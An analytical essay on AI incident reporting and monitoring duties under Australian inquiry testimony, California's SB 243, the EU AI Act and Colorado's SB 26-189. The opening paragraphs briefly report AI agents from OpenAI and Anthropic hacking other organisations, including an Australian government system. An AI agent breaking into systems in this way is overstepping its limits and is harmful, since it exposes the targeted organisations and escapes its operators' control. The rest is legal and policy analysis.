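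The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. Jo Briskey, who chairs the inquiry, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Dave Orr of Anthropic told the same hearing that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). That is easy to promise. Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations, though the company had found no case involving an Australian government system.

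OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay. It emailed an address that Services Australia provides for security tips, where the message sat for almost 36 hours, and the news then took about another week to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI could have phoned. Kwon also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email. Since nobody else was likely to warn the agency, OpenAI had no good reason to wait. Both companies told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering.

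### A companion app on another company's model

Many companion chatbots come from firms that don't have their own model. Suppose four people build an app in which users talk to an imaginary friend. The app sends each message through a large developer's API, and 3,000 Californians use it every week.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like answers and can meet a person's social needs over a continuing relationship, but not ones that a business uses only for customer service. It puts the duties on the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. In this case, the operator is the four-person firm. The model's developer probably isn't an operator just because it supplies the model, but it would be the operator of any companion app it offered itself.

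As the legislature passed it in 2025, the law requires an operator to:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person might think it was human
- have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
- remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to an AI
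- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors, or telling them to engage in sexual conduct

People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law requires the firm to interrupt the conversation with a referral, but not to close an account or alert a parent or the police. OpenAI says ChatGPT had already given Adam Raine such a referral more than 100 times.

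The developer could still see quite a lot. If it keeps logs, it can read what the users write, and its filters could pick out a boy who is planning to kill himself. Even with zero retention, its software receives more than the latest message, because an app normally sends the earlier part of a chat each time so that the model has the context. It may not receive last month's chats unless the firm includes them. The developer also doesn't know the boy's name, his age or how to reach his parents. The firm may know these things, but it has only four staff, and they are probably all asleep at three in the morning.

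In a sensible arrangement, the developer could train the model to break off the role play and give a referral by itself at any hour, and could send the firm an alert with the user's ID. The firm could then decide whether to contact someone. If it never responded to such alerts, the developer could suspend its access. SB 243 requires none of this from the developer. An injured family might still sue the developer under the theory that Garcia used against Google, but she alleged that Google was much more involved than a developer that sells access to a model through a standard API.

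Suppose the developer updates the model, and the new version stops giving referrals when a user talks about suicide while role-playing. The firm is still responsible under SB 243, although it changed nothing. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, only four or five of the firm's users a week would show explicit signs of suicidal intent, so it could easily mistake a month of missed referrals for a quiet week or two. The developer might see the same failure in hundreds of companion apps within days, if it were looking.

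From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. The count leaves out referrals that a chatbot should have made but didn't, so after the faulty update the firm would report a lower number.

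## The EU AI Act: providers, deployers and the reports between them

The European Union's AI Act splits duties between the provider and the deployer and requires them to report to each other, whereas California's companion chatbot law gives nearly all its duties to one company, the operator. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applicants.

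Suppose a French software firm sells a system that ranks job applications, built on a language model that the firm accesses through a large developer's API. The firm has 60 customers in France, Belgium and Spain. One is a Belgian chain of garden centres that receives 200 applications a month, 50 of them from people over 50. The chain's recruiter reads only the top quarter of the ranking. In March 2028 the developer replaces the model with a new version, which happens to give more credit for recent qualifications, so older applicants rank lower. In the first month, only 6 of the 50 older applicants reach the recruiter, instead of the usual 12 or 13.

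The French firm is the provider of the ranking system, and the garden centre chain is its deployer. The developer is the provider of the model, for which the Act has separate rules.

### When the rules start

The date in this example matters because the high-risk duties haven't started yet. They were due to begin for hiring systems on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them, as National Law Review reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

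Many older systems may stay exempt for longer. Under Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly after that date. If the French firm had launched its system in 2026 and never redesigned it, the firm and the garden centres might owe none of the duties below. It is unclear from the article whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are redesigned.

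ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the postponement covers three sections of Chapter III but not the articles on monitoring and incident reports, which are in Chapter IX. Those articles formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start later, so until December 2027 there are arguably no high-risk systems for them to cover.

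### What the garden centres must do

The European Commission publishes the Act online article by article. The deployer's duties are mainly in *Article 26*, and the provider's are in *Article 20*, *Article 72* and *Article 73*.

A deployer must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes, so the French firm largely decides what its customers look for. It could require the garden centres to count each month how many applicants in each age group reach the recruiter. If it only tells the recruiter to check that the rankings look sensible, she could do so and still miss a problem, because she never sees the lowest-ranked three quarters of applicants.

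Even a count would leave some doubt. If the system treated all ages equally, 6 or fewer of 50 older applicants would still reach the recruiter in about one month in 50. A smaller customer with only eight older applicants a month would, under the same assumption, see none of them reach the recruiter in about one month in ten, so it could hardly tell a fault from chance.

But the garden centres must act even without proof of harm. Once they have "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may put at risk people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor, and the national market surveillance authority, without undue delay. They must also stop using the system, so the recruiter goes back to reading all 200 applications.

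The deployer has to keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. That is rather short for hiring, because a woman rejected in April who complains in November could find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log. Scores alone wouldn't reveal a problem with age, and employers often delete rejected applications after a few months for privacy reasons. A careful employer would save the counts for each age group before deleting anything.

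Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, so a rejected applicant of 58 should know that software was involved. But none of these four articles requires anyone to tell her that it was faulty, and the reports go to companies and authorities. If she did find out, she would probably have to sue the employer for discrimination, since the new Product Liability Directive doesn't cover missing out on a job.

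### Whether it is a serious incident

A deployer that identifies a "serious incident" must immediately tell the provider first, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act's definitions, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, include four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
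- a breach of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Our applicants' case would come under the third. EU law prohibits age discrimination in hiring but lets employers justify some differences in treatment, so the garden centres would find it easier to defend the system's scoring than if it had marked down an ethnic group.

The definition is hard to apply to cases like this. Karathanasis (2024), in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, criticises the Act as vague about what makes an incident serious. The Commission was due to publish guidance by 2 August 2025. It issued a draft on 26 September and, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), took comments until 7 November. The draft isn't binding, and a final version could differ.

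The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a breach of fundamental rights as reportable only if it interferes with them significantly and on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The example doesn't mention age, but there seems to be no reason to treat a system that excludes older people more leniently.

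The draft counts indirect harm, including cases where an employer considers only the applications that pass the AI's first check. This answers an argument the French firm might make, that its system only ranked people and the recruiter rejected them.

The requirement of large scale is more troublesome. The garden centres are missing six or seven older applicants a month. If the provider's other 59 customers are of similar size and have the same fault, the total is nearly 400 a month, but only the provider can find that out. The European Commission justifies the requirement on the grounds that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that needed no action. That is reasonable for authorities, but it is a poor test for what a deployer should tell its provider. The garden centres can avoid the question by reporting under the duty to report a risk, which has no such threshold.

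### What the French firm must do

Article 72 requires the provider to have a post-market monitoring system that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses data about how its product performs throughout its lifetime. The data must be good enough to show whether the product still meets the Act's requirements, and the effort should be proportionate to the risk. This duty resembles the German duty of active observation in that the firm can't wait for complaints.

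The firm also needs a written monitoring plan. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a template for the plan in a binding implementing act by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this requirement with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. The hiring rules start three months later, so a firm that wants to build data collection into its product will probably have to begin without the template.

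When the garden centres report the problem, the firm must immediately investigate the cause with them and tell the authorities about the fault and what it has done. If the firm has reason to think that the system no longer complies with the Act, it must also correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. Withdrawing the system only stops new sales, while disabling or recalling it stops existing customers from using it.

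Article 20 then requires the provider to inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers, which here should mean the other 59 employers. The maker of the Therac-25 failed to do this when it told the hospital in Yakima that it knew of no similar injuries.

| Who acts | When | What it must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | It has reason to think normal use may create a risk | Stop using the system; tell the provider or distributor, and the authority | Without undue delay |
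| Deployer | It identifies a serious incident | Tell the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |
| Provider | It has reason to think the system breaks the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it; tell distributors and deployers | Immediately |
| Provider | It learns that the system presents a risk | Investigate with the deployer that reported it; inform the authorities | Immediately |
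| Provider | A serious incident happens | Report to the authority where it happened | 15 days at most |
| Provider | Someone dies | The same | 10 days at most |
| Provider | Critical infrastructure fails, or the incident is a "widespread infringement" | The same | 2 days at most |

The provider should report as soon as it has established that the AI probably caused the incident, without waiting for these maximum periods to end. Under Article 73, the 15 days start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. This could mean that the French firm's 15 days start when the garden centres learn of the incident. Under the draft guidance, they start when the provider itself becomes aware, which seems fairer to a firm whose customer waited two weeks to call.

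The firm might have only two days to report if the discrimination counts as a widespread infringement. That can mean a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the provider's own, and this firm has customers in Belgium and Spain. But the draft's examples of collective interests are the environment, public health and democratic institutions, so it is unclear whether job discrimination would count. The Act allows an incomplete first report, so a cautious firm would send one within two days.

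The firm also has to fix the fault carefully. The Act requires the provider to correct it immediately, but forbids the provider to investigate in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. The draft guidance lists software updates and changes to log files among the alterations to consider. The sensible order is to save the logs and the faulty version, send the first report, and then switch back to the old version. But here the faulty part is a model on somebody else's servers. If the developer has already retired the old version, the firm can't switch back, and if the developer replaces the faulty one, the evidence may disappear.

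A deployer that can't reach the provider must itself make the report to the authority. Freshfields explains that, under the draft, a provider counts as unreachable if it hasn't replied within 24 hours.

### If the deployers send nothing

Nearly everything the French firm did in this example followed from one customer's report. The Act gives providers little assurance of receiving such reports, since Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers" and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers only "where relevant".

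In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out that the Act never explains when information is relevant or how much of it a deployer must send. They think the rules on logs suggest that deployers have to share their logs with the provider, but the Act doesn't state this explicitly. Some deployers don't think monitoring is their responsibility. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an adviser who helps deployers prepare for the Act describes "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception.

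Suppose 20 of the French firm's customers send it monthly counts and the other 40 send nothing. The 20 are probably the more careful employers and may be the ones that occasionally read applications from the bottom of the ranking. The firm's figures could then look better than they would if all 60 reported, and it shouldn't take the silence of the other 40 as a sign that nothing is wrong.

The Act gives the firm no power to make a customer send data. Authorities can penalise a deployer that breaks its duties, but "where relevant" makes it hard to prove that silence was a breach. The firm still has several things it can do:

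- Put the monthly count in the instructions for use. Meyers and colleagues note that providers can use the instructions to specify which data to share. Since the law ties the deployer's monitoring to those instructions, a customer that ignored them would risk breaking the law as well as annoying a supplier.
- Make the count a term of the contract, and suspend customers that persistently refuse.
- Build the count into the software, so that it runs automatically and sends the firm only totals.
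- Use "other sources", which the Act expressly allows. The firm could run paired applications, differing only in their dates, through every new version of the model.

The paired test could have caught this fault on the day the new version arrived, though it finds only the biases that someone thinks to test for. A firm that had done all four would have a good answer if an authority asked why it had missed something. A firm that only emailed a questionnaire once a year, and filed blank replies without following up, could hardly claim to have collected data actively.

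### Police data

Both articles exempt the "sensitive operational data" of law enforcement authorities. The definition covers only data about preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes, and only where disclosing it could jeopardise criminal proceedings. So a police force that used the French firm's system to recruit officers would generally have the same duties as the garden centres.

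Face recognition is a harder case. Suppose a police system that searches recorded video for suspects keeps matching the wrong people from one ethnic group, which is close to one of the draft guidance's examples of a reportable breach. The force could probably send the provider a monthly count of wrong matches without endangering a trial. But the images that would explain the errors come from real investigations, and the force may lawfully withhold them. The provider might then know that its product was failing but not why, unless it could recreate the problem with volunteers' photographs. It would also struggle to check whether the force had called something sensitive merely because it was embarrassing.

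Regulators get a little more information than providers. For searches of this kind, Article 26 requires the police to document each use in the case file and to send annual reports to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. These reports also leave out sensitive operational data, and one report may cover several deployments. A regulator might spot a pattern that the provider couldn't, but annual reporting is slow if the police are stopping the wrong people.

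### When an employer becomes the provider

A deployer can take on all the provider's duties, sometimes without realising it. *Article 25*, in the Commission's text, gives three ways for this to happen. Applied to the garden centres, they work roughly like this:

| What the garden centres do | Do they become the provider? |
|---|---|
| Adjust settings that the French firm planned for and assessed | No |
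| Put their own name on the system | Yes, though a contract can allocate the obligations differently |
| Retrain it on their own past hires, which the firm never planned for | Yes, if this affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements |
| Use a general chatbot to rank applicants | Probably, because they have given it a high-risk purpose |

The last row could surprise many small employers. If a manager pastes 30 applications into a chatbot and asks for the best five, her company may have become the provider of a high-risk system under the Act, even if she thinks of herself as a user. The company would then have to write a monitoring plan and report incidents. That is harsh on a small firm, but somebody has to check whether the tool is fair to applicants, and the chatbot's developer may never have tested it for hiring.

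When someone else becomes the provider of a system, the original provider is no longer responsible for that particular system but must cooperate with the new provider. The Omnibus added a list of what this cooperation includes where relevant: enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The list doesn't mention faults that the original provider discovers later, but the duty arguably covers them, because it extends to whatever the new provider needs to meet its own obligations, which include monitoring.

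The original provider can avoid all this by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If a chatbot developer put that in its terms, an employer that ignored it would have the duties without any right to the developer's help. But the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's sales material, so a developer that advertises its chatbot to recruiters will struggle to argue that it never intended the chatbot for hiring.

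### What suppliers of parts and models must share

The French firm hasn't changed its role, but it still needs help from the model's developer. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to the parts named in the text. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products.

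The Act leaves the contents of the agreement mostly to the parties. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes what suppliers might share. For monitoring, they might share information including significant changes, updates, and newly found risks and limitations. They might also report incidents they have learned about from other systems using the same part. Schnurr also suggests giving the provider relevant logs when the provider suspects a risk, because a firm that uses a model through an API typically cannot see the developer's logs.

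A good agreement for the French firm would therefore require the developer to give notice before changing the model, keep the old version available for a few months, and pass on complaints from other hiring firms. A firm with 60 customers may not have the bargaining power to get all this from a large developer. The Commission's AI Office may publish model contract terms, which would help but would be voluntary.

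In longer supply chains, the provider of a high-risk system may not know all the suppliers. Schnurr compares having every supplier deal directly with the provider to having each company get information from its own supplier and pass it along. Schnurr prefers the second arrangement, because a firm can't sign an agreement with a company it doesn't know about, and would limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, provided they hadn't knowingly accepted such uses.

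The argument for these limits is that suppliers facing vague, open-ended duties may refuse to sell to high-risk firms, including makers of useful medical tools. This is a fair concern, though Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the project, and some suppliers would benefit from narrower duties. A chain also fails when one company in it is careless, as happened when Wyeth's polio warning got no further than a leaflet. Schnurr's own suggestion that suppliers publish general information would partly solve this. A public notice that the March version favours recent qualifications would reach the French firm even if a company in between forgot to forward it.

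### The model developer's own duties

The developer also has duties that apply whether or not its model is used in a high-risk system. *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to give firms that plan to build on them documentation of what the models can and can't do, and to keep it up to date. If the developer learns that its new version marks down older applicants, it should probably add this to the documentation. The article doesn't explicitly require it to alert firms that have already read the earlier documentation. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model is among the most capable.

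The developer of a model that the Act describes as having "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce risks at EU level, and report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and dates from 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the Act. According to Meyers and colleagues, its safety chapter gives examples of how to monitor a model after release, such as collecting feedback from users and talking regularly to affected groups. It also commits developers to giving an adequate number of independent outside evaluators access to the model to support this monitoring. A developer that doesn't follow an approved code must find another way to show the Commission that it complies.

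This monitoring might well miss a bias against older applicants. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* quotes a definition of systemic risk as specific to the most capable models. A bias towards recent qualifications could affect thousands of people through hundreds of products, but a much weaker model could have it too, so it may not count as a systemic risk.

| | Most general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk | High-risk systems |
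|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Model developer | Model developer | System provider |
| Information for the next company | Documentation, unless the model is open-source | Documentation | Instructions for use |
| Monitoring after release | No specific duty | Yes, for systemic risks | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No specific duty | To the AI Office and national authorities | To national authorities |
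| Telling other companies about a fault | Mainly through supplier agreements | Mainly through supplier agreements | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers |

So the developer has to explain the model, and the French firm has to find out whether the ranking is fair and correct it if it isn't. A company that sold its own hiring system built on its own model would have both sets of duties.

Fine-tuning a general-purpose model doesn't usually change who counts as its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies such a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. A hiring firm that fine-tuned the model on a few thousand old applications would fall far below the threshold, but it would still be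 responsible for the system it sold.

### Arguments about the split

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the EU was still negotiating the Act, which until then had dealt mainly with finished systems. Meyers and colleagues recount that firms building on models argued they couldn't be responsible for risks that came from the model, and the model developers replied that they couldn't be responsible for risks that arose only once the model was built into a product. Lawmakers gave each side its own duties, partly to stop them from blaming each other.

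*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) defends this kind of split, arguing that duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The developer controls how it trains the model and can foresee its general weaknesses, while the deployer controls who uses the system, for what, and whether a person checks the result. I find this convincing on who should correct a fault, but less so on who should look for one. The garden centres can see which applicants never reach the recruiter, even though they have almost no control over how the system ranks applicants.

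Meyers and colleagues object most strongly to the lack of duties to share information between the two levels. If a Spanish hiring firm told the developer in April that the new version marked down older people, the developer might have to report this to the AI Office but would have no specific duty to tell the French firm, which might not find out until June. The Act also doesn't oblige hiring firms to tell the developer about serious incidents.

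A supplier agreement could have filled this gap if the French firm had asked for it. Meyers and colleagues also suggest that lawmakers may have spared the developers of less capable models to limit their burden and leave the work to companies that can better tell whether the model or the system caused an incident. That is a good reason not to make a developer investigate every hiring system in Europe, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet about a fault that a customer has already described. The developer might reasonably want to check the complaint first, since recipients would start to ignore its warnings after repeated false alarms, but checking takes days rather than months.

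The paper proposes that industry set up a shared database of incidents, similar to those in aviation and cybersecurity, with protection for trade secrets. Amazon and Microsoft supported or contributed to the paper, which makes its call for model companies to share more somewhat more persuasive, since both supply models themselves. The paper also argues that fixed roles make sense before a product goes on sale, but that afterwards every company should have to share what the others need. Such a general duty would be hard to enforce, because a company could easily evade it by claiming that nobody had asked for the information.

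The computing threshold has drawn criticism too. A small model that reads applications for 10,000 employers could do more damage than a huge one that few people use, and developers can now get strong performance from models trained with much less computing power. The Commission replies that computing power is an imperfect measure but the most suitable one for now, and says it may change its approach. Companies had also asked for a number they could check in advance. This is a decent argument for using the threshold to decide who must run expensive safety evaluations. There is less reason to base the duty to forward warnings on a model's size, because forwarding one takes little effort.

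The gap is widest where neither the system nor the model falls into a category with strict rules. The Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, but an assistant that only answers residents' questions may not qualify. If the model is also below the systemic-risk threshold, the only reporting duty left comes from general product rules. The software firm must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe its assistant presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it could easily persuade itself that giving residents a wrong deadline presents no such risk.

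## American statutes and bills: Colorado, California and Congress

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so some states have written their own rules. Colorado came closest to the European approach. In May 2024 it enacted SB 24-205, which would have made developers and deployers take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI and report any they found. Colorado repealed that law before it took effect and replaced it with SB 26-189, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The new law makes developers explain their systems to deployers, but it doesn't require either to check how the systems behave in use.

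### The law Colorado repealed

Suppose a Denver software firm sells a program that scores rental applicants, and 80 Colorado landlords use it. Each landlord receives about 20 applications a month. After an update, the program gives lower scores to people with a short American rental history, and the landlords start rejecting most applicants who recently arrived from abroad, including many who could easily pay the rent.

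SB 24-205 would have required the firm and the landlords to use reasonable care to protect against known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination. Each landlord would also have needed a risk management programme, an assessment of the software's impact, and a review at least once a year to make sure the software wasn't discriminating. A landlord that discovered discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. If the firm discovered discrimination through its own testing, or received a credible report of it from a landlord, the firm would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

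This chain was fairly complete, but it had weaknesses. In 90 days the 80 landlords would process about 4,800 applications, so thousands of people could get an unfair score while the firm was still within its deadline. Many landlords have fewer than 50 employees, and the law exempted most deployers of that size from the yearly review if they used the system as intended and didn't train it on their own data. The law also didn't expressly require a landlord to tell the firm about a fault, so the attorney general might have learned of it before the only company that could fix it.

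Businesses had other complaints. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), even Governor Jared Polis worried when he signed the 2024 law that it created a "complex compliance regime". Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) lists the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments among the law's most controversial parts. The legislature dropped all three. Senators introduced the replacement on 1 May 2026, the House passed it by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the bill's official history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

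| | SB 24-205 (repealed) | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care against discrimination | Developer and deployer | No duty in this law |
| Review the system in use | Deployer, every year | No duty |
| Report discovered discrimination to the state | Developer and deployer, within 90 days | No duty |
| Warn other deployers about it | Developer, within 90 days | Developer, if it changes the system's stated limitations |
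| Supply documentation and monitoring instructions | Developer | Developer |
| Announce changes to the system | Developer revises a public statement within 90 days | Developer notifies each deployer within a reasonable time |

### What developers must now tell deployers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that uses personal data to produce scores, rankings, predictions and the like, if these materially influence an important decision about someone. The decision must concern education, work, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. Developers of such software must give each deployer:

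- a statement of its intended uses and known harmful uses
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks, and when not to use it
- instructions for using it, monitoring it and having a person review its results
- whatever else the deployer needs to explain decisions to the people affected

The developer must also notify deployers of material updates. It can put the details in public release notes, but it must tell each deployer directly that the notes exist. This improves on the old law in one way, because a landlord is much more likely to read an email than to check a supplier's website for a revised statement.

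An update is material if the developer knows, or reasonably should know, that it is likely to change the results in a way that matters for the intended use. The Denver firm therefore can't excuse its silence by saying it never tested the update. But this standard applies only to changes the developer makes. For a fault that was there from the start, the firm has to disclose only "known limitations". Once it discovers such a fault, it must announce the change in the software's limitations within a reasonable time. The law doesn't set a deadline in days or require the firm to look for these faults.

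Colorado's SB 26-189 requires developers to write monitoring instructions, but it doesn't require deployers, such as landlords, to follow them or to monitor the system. In the EU, by contrast, a deployer must monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions.

Within 30 days of rejecting someone, a deployer must describe the decision and the software's part in it, and explain how to request more information, including the software's name, developer and version. The rejected applicant can ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a person to reconsider the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable. These rights could incidentally produce some monitoring. For example, a tenants' association that collected this information might see that one version of a program kept rejecting people who had just arrived in the country.

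The new law exempts insurers, medical providers and medical devices that the FDA oversees, such as many hospital alarms, from most of its provisions. It also excludes chatbots that only give people information, if nobody markets, configures or intends them for important decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use. The city's benefits assistant would probably be excluded, even though telling a resident the wrong deadline could do as much harm as a wrong decision.

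### The attorney general's draft rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law published the first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), on 11 August. The draft would fill two gaps that matter for monitoring.

Under the draft, a "midstream developer" that builds another company's covered software into its own product must obtain that company's documentation and pass it on. The draft gives the example of a firm whose application uses other companies' language models. But the firm has to obtain documents only "to the extent possible", and there may be none, because a developer that never offered its model for decisions about people may not have had to write any.

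The draft also describes monitoring instructions, which should include, where appropriate, ways to collect and analyse aggregate data and ways to review a single decision. But a landlord with 20 applications a month will collect very little data, and this part of the draft would not require the landlord to send it to the firm.

The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. EPIC, a privacy group, joined other consumer organisations in urging stronger rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups wanted more time to comply. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department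 had offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

Crenshaw also objected to the revised test for when software counts as influencing a decision. The draft would presume influence if the decision-maker had reviewed the software's output about the applicant and the decision agreed with it. He argued that this confuses agreement with influence, because a careful landlord who reached the same answer independently would have to prove it. He has a point, but the alternative is to take the landlord's word, and people are not very good at judging how much the output affected them.

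Only the attorney general can penalise violations of SB 26-189. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee. With so little added funding and staff, the department will mostly act on complaints.

### The xAI lawsuit

The state may not be able to enforce the law at first. On 9 April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the old law. It argued that the law's rules against discrimination would make developers alter their models' outputs to suit the state's preferred views. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), the federal Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. This was the first time the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law under a presidential order of December 2025.

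Colorado agreed to pause enforcement. Under an order of 27 April, the attorney general can't investigate or penalise violations of the old law, or of any replacement passed in the same session, that occur before the 14th day after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI hasn't had to file that request yet. Davis Wright Tremaine put the filing deadline at 11 June, four weeks after Polis signed the new law. But the order by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) sets it at 28 days after the "final adoption of rulemaking", and the rules were still a draft in October. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described enforcement as suspended that month. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the starting date.

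So the law can apply before anyone enforces it. If the attorney general adopted the rules on 20 December, xAI would have until 17 January to file. If the judge then ruled two months later, violations up to 31 March would go unpenalized. A developer that sent its customers no documentation all winter might face no penalty for those months, though it would have to comply by April.

xAI may also need a new argument. Its main target was the duty to prevent discrimination, which the new law doesn't contain. A duty to describe a product's limits to the businesses that buy it is harder to portray as the state imposing its opinions.

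### How section 6-1-1707 divides the blame

Section 6-1-1707 covers lawsuits under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, and SB 26-189 creates no new right to sue. The section confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable when software materially influenced a decision, and it divides fault between them according to how much each was to blame.

Suppose a court finds that a rejected tenant suffered $100,000 of harm. The Denver firm released the update without testing it, and the landlord ignored instructions to compare results for different groups every three months. If the court assigns 70% of the fault to the firm and 30% to the landlord, the firm owes $70,000 and the landlord owes $30,000. The section doesn't by itself require either to cover the other's share, so if the landlord is bankrupt, the tenant may lose $30,000 unless some other law helps her.

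This gives the monitoring instructions some force. No inspector will penalise a landlord for ignoring them, but a court dividing the blame would almost certainly consider it. The firm also gains a reason to write instructions that a landlord can realistically follow, because a vague sentence about "regular review" wouldn't shift much blame onto the landlord.

The firm is liable under the section only to the extent that the landlord used the program in a way that the firm "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". If a landlord used tenant scores to choose building caretakers, the landlord would be responsible for the result. On a natural reading, any one item on the list is enough to make the firm liable. A contract that forbids using the program for hiring might therefore not protect the firm if its salespeople had been recommending that use.

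The section also bans some indemnities, which are promises to pay for another party's legal losses. Neither the firm nor the landlords can make the other cover their own liability for discrimination. Without this ban, a large developer could demand an indemnity in every contract and would then have less reason to test its updates. A developer can still be indemnified if a deployer put the software to an unintended use and the developer met its documentation duties. Both sides can also buy insurance, which again weakens the incentive to test, though an insurer may well ask how they monitor the software before it sets a price.

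### What a developer gains or loses by knowing

Suppose the Denver firm's program includes a ranking component from another company, which advertises the component for scoring people. That company normally counts as a developer too, with its own documentation duties. But SB 26-189 makes an exception if someone builds the component into covered software without the maker's "actual knowledge". A company that asks its customers what they are building may therefore acquire duties it could have avoided by not asking.

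Knowledge has other disadvantages for a developer, which must disclose each limitation it discovers. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, but doesn't have to if the company broke the law knowingly.

The developer's support staff might learn that the landlord is using tenant scores to choose caretakers, a use the developer didn't intend. SB 26-189 doesn't require the developer to tell the landlord to stop, because the documentation duties don't cover that use and section 6-1-1707 protects the developer from liability for it. But if an engineer adjusts the settings to suit job applicants, the developer has configured the program for hiring and may lose that protection. A cautious lawyer would therefore tell the engineer not to help, but might not advise anyone to warn the landlord.

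A developer still has good reasons to find out how its system performs in use. It can correct a fault before more people are harmed, and if someone sues, a record of how the deployer used the system may be its best defence. SB 26-189 leaves product liability and other state law in place, and complying with it is not in itself a defence. A court hearing an ordinary negligence claim can still ask what the developer should have known. Staying ignorant therefore saves a developer more paperwork than liability, and deployers miss the warnings that the paperwork would have given them.

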